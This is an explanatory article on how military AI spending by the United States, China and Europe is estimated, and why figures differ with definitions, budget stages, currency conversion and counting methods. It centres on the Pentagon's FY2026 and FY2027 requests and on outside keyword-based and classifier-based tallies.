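# Military AI spending by China, the United States and Europe: how the estimates are made and what they measure

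## What a figure for military AI spending can refer to

Military AI spending is the money a defence organisation spends on artificial intelligence. It covers AI research and the software and computers that run AI, and some estimates also include the vehicles and weapons that carry it. The United States, China and many European countries all spend money on military AI, but none of their governments publishes a complete figure that outsiders could compare with another country's, so research institutes, journalists and market analysts make their own estimates.

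Those estimates can differ greatly, even for the same country and year. The defence news outlet C4ISRNET (2024) reported that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) asked Congress in March 2024 for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. A few months later, Deltek's market research report *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) put AI spending in the research and purchasing parts of the same request at $20.9 billion, nearly twelve times as much.

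Deltek's analysts searched for keywords and counted the full budget of any programme that used AI or machine learning even in part, because the budget documents do not break down a programme's spending by technology. They warn that the total is not the Pentagon's AI budget. The official figure of $1.8 billion is probably too low. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller at the time, told reporters that AI was "in so many places" that the figure did not necessarily reflect AI's impact, and promised a proper inventory.

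The gap is even wider within one later document, a summary of the FY2027 request by the Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025. The department's *Overview* (2026) lists $2.2 billion for research and development on AI techniques, and $58.5 billion for AI together with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. Elsewhere, it describes the whole $58.5 billion as investment in AI. A journalist could therefore cite the document for either sum as the Pentagon's AI request.

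### AI, autonomy and the things around them

In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no consensus on what AI or autonomy means, either in the scientific literature or among security officials. The official definitions they collected leave a budget analyst much room to decide what counts as AI spending. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Congress wrote a five-part definition into law for FY2019, one part of which covers any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. John Launchbury, a former office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, defined AI as "a programmed ability to process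 information", which would cover most of the Pentagon's software, including its payroll systems.

Machine learning is a narrower category than AI and covers only software that derives its behaviour from data, such as an image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had written, were AI in Launchbury's sense but not machine learning.

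Autonomy concerns how much a system does without a person, whatever technique it uses. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, distinguished automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which can choose among courses of action using information about their situation. A remotely operated system may be neither, because a pilot in a ground station may do all the flying. The Pentagon's FY2027 budget request nonetheless groups autonomous systems with remotely operated ones, requesting $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems".

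Konaev and colleagues searched the 2,312 pieces of research described in the FY2020 science and technology budget for words associated with AI and with autonomy. They matched 789 pieces to autonomy and 287 to AI, with 198 counted in both. So about 69 per cent of the AI research was also autonomy research, but only a quarter of the autonomy research was also AI research. The exact proportions depend partly on the keyword lists, since the autonomy list included words as general as "algorithm" and "automatic". Still, an autonomy total used as an estimate for AI is likely to include a great deal of other work.

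It is also hard to decide how much spending on command-and-control software and computing infrastructure to count as AI spending. Command-and-control software collects reports from sensors, shows commanders where forces are and carries orders back to them. Armed forces used such software long before machine learning, and AI may perform only some tasks in a current version, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images. Computing infrastructure means the data centres, processors and networks used for AI and for much else. Leaving out both categories gives a much smaller figure for the United States, because infrastructure alone accounts for $46.0 billion of the $58.5 billion in the FY2027 request.

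### Counting one drone

In an invented example, a navy pays $100 million for a drone that refuels other aircraft in flight. The airframe, engine and radios account for $90 million, and software for the other $10 million. Most of that software is conventional flight control, but $2 million pays for a machine-learning model that recognises the aircraft coming in to refuel. Three analysts could correctly record different amounts from this purchase: $2 million for machine learning, $10 million for autonomy software, or the full $100 million for autonomous systems.

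The Pentagon's request for FY2026 had this problem on a large scale. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, and a senior defence official broke the sum down for DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*:

- $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft
- $1.7 billion for systems on the water
- $734 million for underwater systems
- $210 million for ground vehicles
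- $1.2 billion for the autonomy software that works across all of them

The software line comes to about 9 per cent of the total. The Navy's autonomy money, which the Navy puts at $5.3 billion, included the purchase of three MQ-25s, carrier-based drones that refuel other aircraft, much like those in the invented example. But $1.2 billion is not an exact measure of AI spending either, because each aircraft presumably comes with its own software, the cost of which is counted in the aircraft line.

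Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion scattered across procurement and other accounts, so a reader cannot check it in one place. Estimates also differ on whether to count weapons that shoot drones down. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) included them, so its total for FY2027 was about $21 billion higher than the Pentagon's figure for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

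### From request to payment

A published figure can come from any of several stages of public spending. In the United States, the administration sends Congress a budget request. Congress passes an authorisation act, which approves programmes and recommends amounts but does not fund them. An appropriations act then gives the Pentagon legal power to commit funds. Officials award contracts, and the government pays as the contractors do the work, which may take years.

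The early stages are the least certain. In its FY2027 request, the Pentagon sought $1,100 billion in discretionary funding, which Congress grants through yearly appropriations acts, and $350 billion in mandatory funding, which in this case would come from a separate reconciliation bill (budget legislation that can pass the Senate on a simple majority). The Pentagon's total assumes that Congress will pass that bill. Nearly four fifths of the $58.5 billion requested for AI and CJADC2 depends on that bill, because the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure is mandatory funding.

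A contract award is firmer, but its stated value may be only a maximum. In 2025 the US Army gave the data analysis company Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race*. That sum is the most the Army may buy under the contract, not the amount it has bought.

Payment can lag far behind allocation. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute whose figures for world military spending are the most widely used, tracked the extra money that Congress gave the Pentagon to support Ukraine. Congress allocated $127 billion between 2022 and 2025, but the government had paid out only $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025. This money was not specifically for AI, but the gap shows how much smaller a sum can be at one stage of spending than at another. Comparing a US budget request with a list of signed Chinese contracts implicitly mixes stages in the same way.

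### Research, purchases and sums for several years

Defence ministries separate research and development (R&D), which pays for creating a technology, from procurement, which pays for finished equipment. In Deltek's count for the FY2025 request, $19.8 billion of the $20.9 billion was R&D, so a count of procurement alone would have come to little more than $1 billion.

Across their whole defence budgets, EU member states spent €115 billion on procuring equipment and €17 billion on R&D in 2025, according to EDR Magazine's *EU Defence Spending hits €418 BN in 2025* (2026). A search of European R&D budgets would therefore cover about 4 per cent of defence spending and miss any AI bought as part of a tank or aircraft.

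Software is hard to divide this way because developers keep changing it after delivery. The Pentagon has pilot programmes that can pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from a single budget category, and Defense One (2025) put their potential funding for FY2026 at $1.07 billion. This money counts as R&D in the accounts even when it pays for software in daily use.

A figure for one year can also include money meant for several. The Pentagon describes its $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure as a multi-year investment, but the FY2027 request includes the whole amount. As an illustration, if the Pentagon spent the money evenly over five years, the annual amount would be $9.2 billion, and the FY2027 figure for AI and CJADC2 would fall from $58.5 billion to $21.7 billion. The lower figure would be the one to compare with a rival's annual spending.

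### Secret and dual-use money

Some military AI spending cannot be seen in public budgets, either because it is classified or because the budget gives too little detail. By Defense One's reading of the FY2026 request, classified US programmes would gain $7.5 billion in R&D funding, and nobody outside government can tell how much of that is for AI. Secrecy is much greater in Russia, where SIPRI estimates that classified spending made up about 79 per cent of the national defence budget in 2025. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) gives national defence a single line in its list of main spending items, with no breakdown by technology or even by service.

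Dual-use spending serves both civilian and military purposes, so an analyst may know the amount but not whether to count it as military. The Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Its payments for that service are military spending on almost any definition. The far larger sums that AI companies spent on training the models are not, although the armed forces benefit from them. China's central government budgeted 426.4 billion yuan for science and technology in 2026, and an estimator has to decide how much of it, if any, is military. That decision can easily change the estimate by more than the total value of the visible defence contracts.

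### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

Comparing spending across countries requires converting it into one currency. The market exchange rate gives the number of dollars that a sum of yuan would buy. Purchasing power parity (PPP) instead compares what the money buys in its own country. An analyst prices the same basket of goods and services in both countries and uses the ratio of the two prices as the exchange rate.

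Suppose a Chinese military AI project costs 690 million yuan. At a market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate in early 2026, that is $100 million. If a basket of goods and services priced at $100 in the United States costs 345 yuan in China (a ratio invented for easy arithmetic), the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is 3.45 yuan to the dollar, and the same project counts as $200 million.

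The better answer depends on what the project buys. PPP suits the salaries of local engineers but suits imported processors badly, since a Chinese buyer pays the world price for those. If half of the 690 million yuan went on salaries and half on imported chips, a sensible conversion would apply the PPP rate to the first half and the market rate to the second, for a total of $150 million.

The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) can greatly change a spending figure. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts Russian defence spending in 2025 at €132 billion at market rates and about €282 billion at PPP. The agency used a general basket of goods and says a military basket would probably raise the PPP figure further. For AI spending, a specific basket may well lower the PPP figure instead, because AI depends on expensive chips.

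### Total defence budgets

Total defence spending gives a sense of scale, though the totals also come from different budget stages and use different definitions. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 2026 budget on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Report on China's central and local budgets* (2026). The defence line in the ministry's draft was 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion at the exchange rate in China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*), up 7 per cent.

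| Budget | Year | Amount | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | FY2025 | $861.9 billion | Final amount granted | Department of War |
| Pentagon | FY2026 | $1,009.1 billion | Enacted | Department of War |
| Pentagon | FY2027 | $1,450 billion | Requested | Department of War |
| EU 27 | 2025 | €418 billion | Spent | European Defence Agency |
| EU 27 | 2026 | €454 billion (2025 prices) | Projected | European Defence Agency |
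| China | 2026 | 1.9096 trillion yuan | Official budget | China's Ministry of Finance |

SIPRI's comparable figures for total military spending in 2025, at market exchange rates, are $954 billion for the United States, an estimated $336 billion for China and $864 billion for Europe. The European figure covers much more than the EU because it includes Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Chinese figure is well above the official defence budget because SIPRI adds an estimate of military spending outside the budget's defence line.

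AI is a small part of these totals on any count. Deltek's $20.9 billion is about 2.4 per cent of the Pentagon's FY2025 budget, and the official $1.8 billion is about 0.2 per cent. Two published figures for the FY2027 budget request differ by $50 billion, which is almost as much as the Pentagon requested in total under AI and CJADC2. DefenseScoop (2026) gave the request as $1.5 trillion and the Pentagon's own summary gives $1.45 trillion, probably because the larger figure includes defence work at other departments.

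Estimators use several kinds of evidence to identify the AI spending within these totals. For the United States, they can use the Pentagon's own request or, as Deltek did, search budget lines and contracts for keywords. China publishes no such detail, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish contract award notices, which record a military buyer's choice of supplier and sometimes the price. CSET's analysts used 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. Other researchers start from China's public finance totals and infer how much could be going to military AI. In Europe, where the money comes from national ministries as well as EU funds, estimators have to add up individual programmes.

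## What the Pentagon's own budget request counts as AI

Most of the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and CJADC2 in FY2027 would pay for data centres and computers. The Department of War lists four parts:

- $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, a network of government-owned data centres and supercomputers
- $6.8 billion to build AI into platforms, systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make decisions, and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data among the armed services
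- $2.2 billion for R&D on AI techniques

These parts add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unaccounted for. Rounding could explain at most about $0.25 billion of that. The Pentagon introduces the list with the word "including", which suggests that it left out some smaller items. The same overview also names two AI programmes without giving their cost: the War Data Platform, which brings together data from across the department, and GenAI.mil, the platform for commercial AI models. Either could account for some of the difference.

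The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which covers only the $350 billion of mandatory funding, contains two more candidates. One is $500 million for "pace setting projects", meant to show how fast the Pentagon can adopt AI in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance. That would fit within the missing $1.2 billion.

The other item, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", would not fit. It is also larger than either the sum for R&D or the sum for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, so if the Pentagon counted it in the $58.5 billion as a single item, it must be part of the $6.8 billion for integration. If the Pentagon left it out, the full AI request is at least $60.9 billion. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon included it.

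The $6.8 billion is the hardest part to interpret. The Pentagon describes it as money for putting AI into systems that support analysis, communication, manoeuvre, sensing and other military and business activities. A fighter aircraft with an AI-assisted radar would fit that description, but the overview does not say whether budget officials would count the radar's software, the whole radar or the whole aircraft. Deltek's analysts counted whole programmes for FY2025. If the Pentagon did the same, much of the $6.8 billion is not for AI.

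The total probably also omits some AI funding. The Pentagon requested $1.0 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which it counts as support for the defence industry. The fund could invest in AI hardware, as well as minerals, energy and manufacturing.

### Five totals from one request

An analyst could defend any of five totals for AI from this one request, depending on how much to include.

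| What the analyst counts | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| R&D on AI techniques | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Integration of AI into systems | $6.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| AI Arsenal and the missing $1.2 billion | $47.2 billion | $58.5 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $112.5 billion |

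The largest total is 51 times the smallest. The $9.0 billion total is probably the most useful of the five for measuring AI in a fairly narrow sense. It covers both developing AI and using it, whereas the $2.2 billion total leaves out nearly everything soldiers would use. Adding Maven and the Joint Fires Network is reasonable but brings in some conventional software. The Pentagon calls Maven an AI-enabled system but does not describe the Joint Fires Network that way.

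The $9.0 billion figure excludes all of the AI Arsenal, which is a weakness because AI systems need computers to run on. Spreading the AI Arsenal evenly over five years, as in the earlier illustration, would add $9.2 billion a year and bring the total to $18.2 billion.

The $112.5 billion may count some money twice. The Pentagon lists AI and autonomous systems as separate items, but it also mentions "advanced autonomous systems" when describing its AI investments. Spending on software that steers a drone could therefore be counted under both.

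The AI Arsenal's $46.0 billion is in separate budget lines from the $54.0 billion drone request, so only the other $12.5 billion of the AI total could be counted in both. The two requests together therefore come to between $100.0 billion and $112.5 billion. The higher figure is correct only if there is no overlap, which the Pentagon has not confirmed.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon says it now buys processors piecemeal, with different offices owning separate clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. It calls this inefficient and too expensive to sustain. Through the AI Arsenal, it wants to replace these clusters with large shared data centres for training models, regional centres near the military's main commands, and computers in containers that troops can take into the field. Contractors would own and operate some of the capacity.

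News reports and budget tables give at least three different sums for this programme, because the Pentagon divided the money among three budget lines:

| Title of the budget line | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |

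OSD is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the Defense Information Systems Agency runs the Pentagon's networks. The full request is $46.0 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* put the plan at $29.5 billion, which is the OSD line alone. Searching the three lines' titles for "artificial intelligence" would find only $4.2 billion, because the largest line's title does not mention AI.

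The OSD line also includes the $1.0 billion for the National Security Investment Fund. That is probably why DefenseScoop reported that the AI Arsenal money would help establish the fund, although the Pentagon lists the two separately.

The $29.5 billion would pay to build secure data centres at several sites and equip them with an initial fleet of GPUs and supercomputers. The Pentagon does not itemise the $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance. Such funding normally pays for running costs and services, so it may cover rented commercial capacity, electricity and staff.

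The Pentagon plans to share the AI Arsenal's computing power with the intelligence agencies, and an official told DefenseScoop that it would support the use of AI throughout the federal government. The $46.0 billion is therefore the most the request would spend on military AI infrastructure under this programme. The military share depends on how much computing power the other agencies would use, and the Pentagon has published no estimate of that.

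### Drone Dominance

Drone Dominance is the Pentagon's initiative to buy drones quickly in large numbers and to defend against enemy ones. The FY2027 request for it is $53.6 billion, all of it mandatory funding. The Department of War divides the money into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the water
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones at more than 250 sites
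- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion for training and organising the people who would operate them

The part closest to AI is the software for collaborative autonomy, at about 8 per cent of the total. The drones will also contain some AI, but the Pentagon does not give its cost separately. If none of the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy software is already in the AI total, adding it to the $11.3 billion for research, integration, Maven and the Joint Fires Network gives $15.8 billion. That is a rough figure for AI and autonomy software, excluding data centres and vehicles.

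Reporters cited several other sums for drones, most of which are correct figures for slightly different things. The $54.6 billion that Bloomberg Government reported is the whole request for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Pentagon set up the group in 2025 as the successor to Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the group received $225.9 million in FY2026, so the request would multiply its budget by more than 240. That request includes all the Drone Dominance money, and the remaining $1.0 billion is probably the group's regular discretionary funding.

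The $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems is close to this sum by coincidence. It leaves out the $14.4 billion for defences against drones, but includes $14.8 billion for drones that other parts of the Pentagon would buy or develop.

A figure of $74 billion or $75 billion covers both drones and the weapons that counter them. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the request had $53.6 billion for drones and logistics plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft. Two non-overlapping amounts in the published tables also add up to $74.6 billion: $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for all counter-drone work.

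The Pentagon's overview describes the $20.6 billion in two incompatible ways. In the first chapter, the sum covers only counter-drone work and includes the $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance. In the third, it is additional to Drone Dominance and also pays for attack drones, the MQ-25 and drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Adding $20.6 billion to $53.6 billion, as the third chapter implies, gives $74.2 billion. The most likely explanation is that someone used the counter-drone figure in place of Hurst's $21 billion, which is almost the same size but covers other things.

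| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $39.2 billion | Drone Dominance without defences against drones |
| $53.6 billion | All of Drone Dominance |
| $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the Pentagon |
| $54.6 billion | Everything requested for the DAWG |
| About $74 billion to $75 billion | Drones and counter-drone weapons across the Pentagon |

The Pentagon classes all $53.6 billion as R&D, even though nearly a third of it is for buying drones and another quarter is for logistics. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, defended this by arguing that drone designs now change within weeks, so the Pentagon would keep developing and buying new versions rather than order one model for years.

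That is a reasonable argument for flexible funding, but such funding makes the R&D label a poor guide to what the money buys. The AI Arsenal has the opposite problem, because none of its money is classed as R&D. A search of only the R&D budget would find all of Drone Dominance, including its shipping containers, but miss the AI Arsenal.

### What the FY2026 request called AI

A year earlier, the Pentagon gave no total for AI. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) mentions "crucial" investments in AI but gives no amount. The same chapter does give sums for other technologies, such as $2.9 billion for microelectronics and $223.7 million for an office that develops laser and microwave weapons. The Pentagon's explanation was that AI is a capability that will "pervade every system" rather than a single technology. Mike McCord described much the same difficulty when he presented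 the $1.8 billion for FY2025.

The request included $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which some of the press reported as AI spending. The official who announced the sum to DefenseScoop spoke only of autonomy, but CDO Magazine (2025) called it a record investment in "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy". The magazine also reported that the Pentagon had given these capabilities a dedicated budget line for the first time, whereas Sherman found the money spread over 348 lines.

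CDO Magazine lists only $200 million as AI, for "AI and automation technologies". It presents this sum, about 1.5 per cent of the $13.4 billion autonomy request, as an addition to that request.

The $200 million counts only money labeled as AI, not everything the Pentagon planned to spend on AI in FY2026. The Pentagon's overview also describes AI projects within the cyber budget, such as software that helps analysts hunt for intruders in military networks, but it does not list their costs separately.

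Drone Dominance has a very different mix from the FY2026 autonomy request:

| Purpose | Share of the $13.4 billion for autonomy, FY2026 | Share of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 90% | 31% |
| Autonomy software | 9% | 8% |
| Defences against drones | Separate request of $3.1 billion | 27% |
| Logistics | Not listed | 25% |
| Training and organisation | Not listed | 8% |

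Software has a similar share in both lists, but logistics and training appear only in the FY2027 list, which complicates any claim about growth. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in FY2026 and $54.0 billion under the same label in FY2027, a fourfold increase. Without the roughly $17.9 billion for logistics and training, the increase is about 2.7-fold. Excluding all of Drone Dominance leaves $14.8 billion, about a tenth more than the whole FY2026 request.

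A one-year growth rate for AI itself can't be calculated, because the FY2026 overview has no total to compare with the $58.5 billion. Comparing it with the $1.8 billion for FY2025 would suggest a 32-fold rise in two years. Most of that would come from the AI Arsenal, which did not exist in FY2025, and some from the decision to count CJADC2 alongside AI.

### Multi-year, mandatory and classified money

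About three quarters of the $112.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, or $85.2 billion, is mandatory funding meant for several years. This includes the AI Arsenal's $46.0 billion and $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance. The other $27.3 billion is mostly regular annual funding, so it is the better figure to compare with another country's yearly budget.

The Pentagon has not published how many years the $85.2 billion should last, but earlier mandatory funding gives some idea of the pace. In 2025 Congress passed a reconciliation law with about $150 billion for defence. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, only half of that money. Payments come later still. So even if Congress had granted the AI Arsenal in full, the Pentagon would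 probably have spent only a fraction of the $46.0 billion during FY2027.

Unlike in the secret budgets of Russia or China, the sums in the Pentagon's request are often public and only their purpose is secret. The clearest case is the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, which the Pentagon says publicly only will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The money is in a budget line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations, which sounds closer to command and control than to AI research. The Pentagon also keeps some details of Drone Dominance classified, so outsiders cannot check the five-part breakdown against a list of purchases.

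### What Congress had done by December 2026

The request depended on three bills, and Congress had not completed any of them by 5 December 2026, more than two months into FY2027.

Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the authorisation act by 18 votes to 9. The bill would create a command for autonomous systems, equal in rank to the commands that direct US forces in each region. For a selection of major weapon systems, the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the House proposed $1.7 billion more in discretionary funding than the Pentagon had requested, while the Senate committee matched the request overall.

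Reconciliation mattered far more to AI, and it was in serious trouble. The approach had worked a year earlier. The FY2026 request assumed $113.3 billion in mandatory funding, and the Pentagon allocated $151.5 billion to that year from the 2025 law. For FY2027 it sought more than twice as much this way. In July, House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defence (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, Newsweek). The House adopted that plan by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections in November.

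The Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, which left the Republicans a few weeks to pass a bill on their own. President Trump urged them to do so at once. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it was an "open question" whether the votes existed, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'* quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as suggesting that a bill with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects. The AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance alone come to $99.6 billion, so a bill of that size could have funded both in full only by leaving out almost everything else, including munitions and missile defence.

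On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that a large reconciliation bill for defence would probably not pass and ruled out using reconciliation for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still hoped to reach the full defence total through "different vehicles". The same outlet reported that the Pentagon planned to establish its new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support for the command in the final authorisation act looked weak.

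That left the regular appropriations bill. Members of both chambers' appropriations committees had criticised the Pentagon's plan from the start. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" in a report that MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* quotes. The Senate committee argued that manufacturers will not expand their factories based on one-time funding, and pointed out that the Pentagon had even requested multi-year munitions contracts as a one-time expense.

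The Pentagon answered that reconciliation suits large, one-time investments. That is a better defence of the AI Arsenal than of munitions, because a data centre needs building only once. But its processors need replacing, and more than a quarter of the AI Arsenal request is for operation and maintenance, which would presumably recur every year.

In November the Senate committee's Republicans released a bill that moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into regular funding. Their summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes $40.6 billion for multi-year munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. If both came from the mandatory request, less than $20 billion of the $69 billion remained for everything else, so the bill could not have moved all of the $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal. The committee kept its total almost equal to the administration's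 discretionary request. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators' $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that the committee made room for the additions by cutting elsewhere, including in shipbuilding and R&D.

Both committees also proposed far less for drones than the Pentagon wanted. The House Appropriations Committee offered $1 billion for the DAWG, about what the Pentagon had apparently requested for it outside Drone Dominance. The Senate bill includes an additional $3 billion for the group. Even if that is on top of the regular $1 billion, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of the $54.6 billion request. The House committee offered $1.4 billion for the task force that leads the Pentagon's defences against drones, and the Senate bill includes $2 billion for it.

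Without the mandatory money, the Pentagon's AI request shrinks to its discretionary part, which is $12.5 billion at most, or about $9.6 billion if the original total included the pace-setting projects and AI-enabled deterrence. Even this part was not yet law. Temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that the Pentagon would have to operate on a stopgap law for the whole year. Such a law would extend regular funding but not programmes that depend on reconciliation. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expected the final defence budget to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the White House wanted, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

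## Outside counts of US spending from budget lines and contracts

Before FY2027, the Pentagon's published AI figures covered only part of its AI spending. The defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk (2019) pointed out that the R&D budget had no programme specifically for AI, so the money was spread across hundreds of programmes with other names. Researchers who wanted a fuller total had to build one from budget documents or contract records.

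The official figures were $927 million in the FY2020 request, $841 million for FY2021, $874 million for FY2022 and, according to Roll Call (2024), $1.1 billion for FY2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the FY2021 and FY2022 figures included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office, but only some other AI investments. GAO also surveyed 39 defence organisations and found that they had no consistent way to define or track AI.

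In April 2021 JAIC gave Congress an inventory of 685 budget accounts that included AI work, but no total cost, because the budget documents do not list AI separately. The inventory left out classified work and anything paid for with operation and maintenance funds. One of the omissions was JAIC's own operating budget, which the official spending figures did include. JAIC could not estimate how many activities were missing. Under Pentagon rules, the department's organisations also do not have to report information technology inside weapon systems, because the budget does not show it separately.

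GAO recommended a plan to complete the inventory, and closed that recommendation after the Pentagon gave the White House budget office a road map for recording AI investments. The Pentagon still published no AI total with its FY2026 request.

### Choosing what to search for and what to count

With each budget request, the Pentagon sends Congress thousands of pages of justification books, which describe its R&D programmes and the money it wants for them. An analyst extracts the descriptions, searches them for words associated with AI, and adds up the money for the matches. The total depends heavily on how much money the analyst counts for each match.

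The largest unit in the budget books is the programme element, which is divided into projects and then into smaller pieces of research that Konaev and colleagues call components. The choice of unit can change how much spending is counted as AI. For example, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives is a programme element worth $1.15 billion over FY2018 to FY2024. Its description lists AI alongside nanotechnology, sensor networks and other fields, so a count of whole programme elements includes the full $1.15 billion. A count by component includes none of it, because none of the six components mentions an AI keyword.

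Counting components is more precise but misses some money, because not every project breaks down its costs that far. Konaev and colleagues therefore made both counts and added a maximum, which combines all matching programme elements with the matching projects and components found elsewhere. Their totals cover basic, applied and advanced research at DARPA and the armed services, for FY2018 to FY2020 together:

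| | Components | Whole programme elements | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Autonomy | $15.5 billion | $14.3 billion | $23.4 billion |

The two lower AI totals agree only because differences within them happen to offset each other. Counting whole programme elements raises DARPA's share from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. But it cuts the total for advanced research from $1.3 billion to $0.2 billion, because most of the AI work there belongs to programme elements whose own descriptions don't mention AI.

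The totals also depend on the search terms. Cornillie's 2019 count for Bloomberg Government, *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, used five: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. These matched 346 activities in the FY2020 R&D request, worth $4.0 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised the count to 678 activities, worth more than $7.9 billion.

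Konaev and colleagues used about 100 AI terms. Some, such as "image processing", also describe a lot of conventional software. Others, such as "autonomous vehicle", contain a word from their separate autonomy list, so research that matched them automatically counted as both AI and autonomy. This is another reason the two fields overlap so much in their results.

A classifier can learn which words matter instead of relying on a fixed list. In *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, Peltier (2020) sorted 1,200 R&D programmes by hand into AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons and several other categories, and used some of them to train a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Its inputs were how often each word appeared in a programme's description, adjusted for how common the word was overall. The model did significantly better than a simple keyword search on test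 programmes, so Peltier used it to sort the remaining 10,000 or so in the FY2020 and FY2021 requests. The AI category came to $1.36 billion for FY2020 and $1.98 billion for FY2021.

The model had to put each programme in a single category, even if the programme funded several technologies. It labelled one programme as quantum technology although the money also went to autonomy, cyber, electronic warfare and other areas. A programme for AI-controlled drones could likewise be counted under autonomy rather than AI, which may be one reason why Peltier's AI total is much lower than Cornillie's.

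### Why the outside totals are higher than the official one

For FY2020, the highest of these counts is more than eight times the official figure. All of the sums are requests.

| Who counted | What they counted | FY2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Its own list of AI and machine-learning projects | $0.93 billion |
| Peltier | R&D programmes that the classifier labelled as AI | $1.36 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues | Whole programme elements in early-stage research | $2.0 billion |
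| Cornillie | R&D activities that matched five AI terms | $4.0 billion |
| Konaev and colleagues | Maximum for early-stage research | $4.1 billion |
| Cornillie | R&D activities that matched AI or autonomy terms | $7.9 billion |

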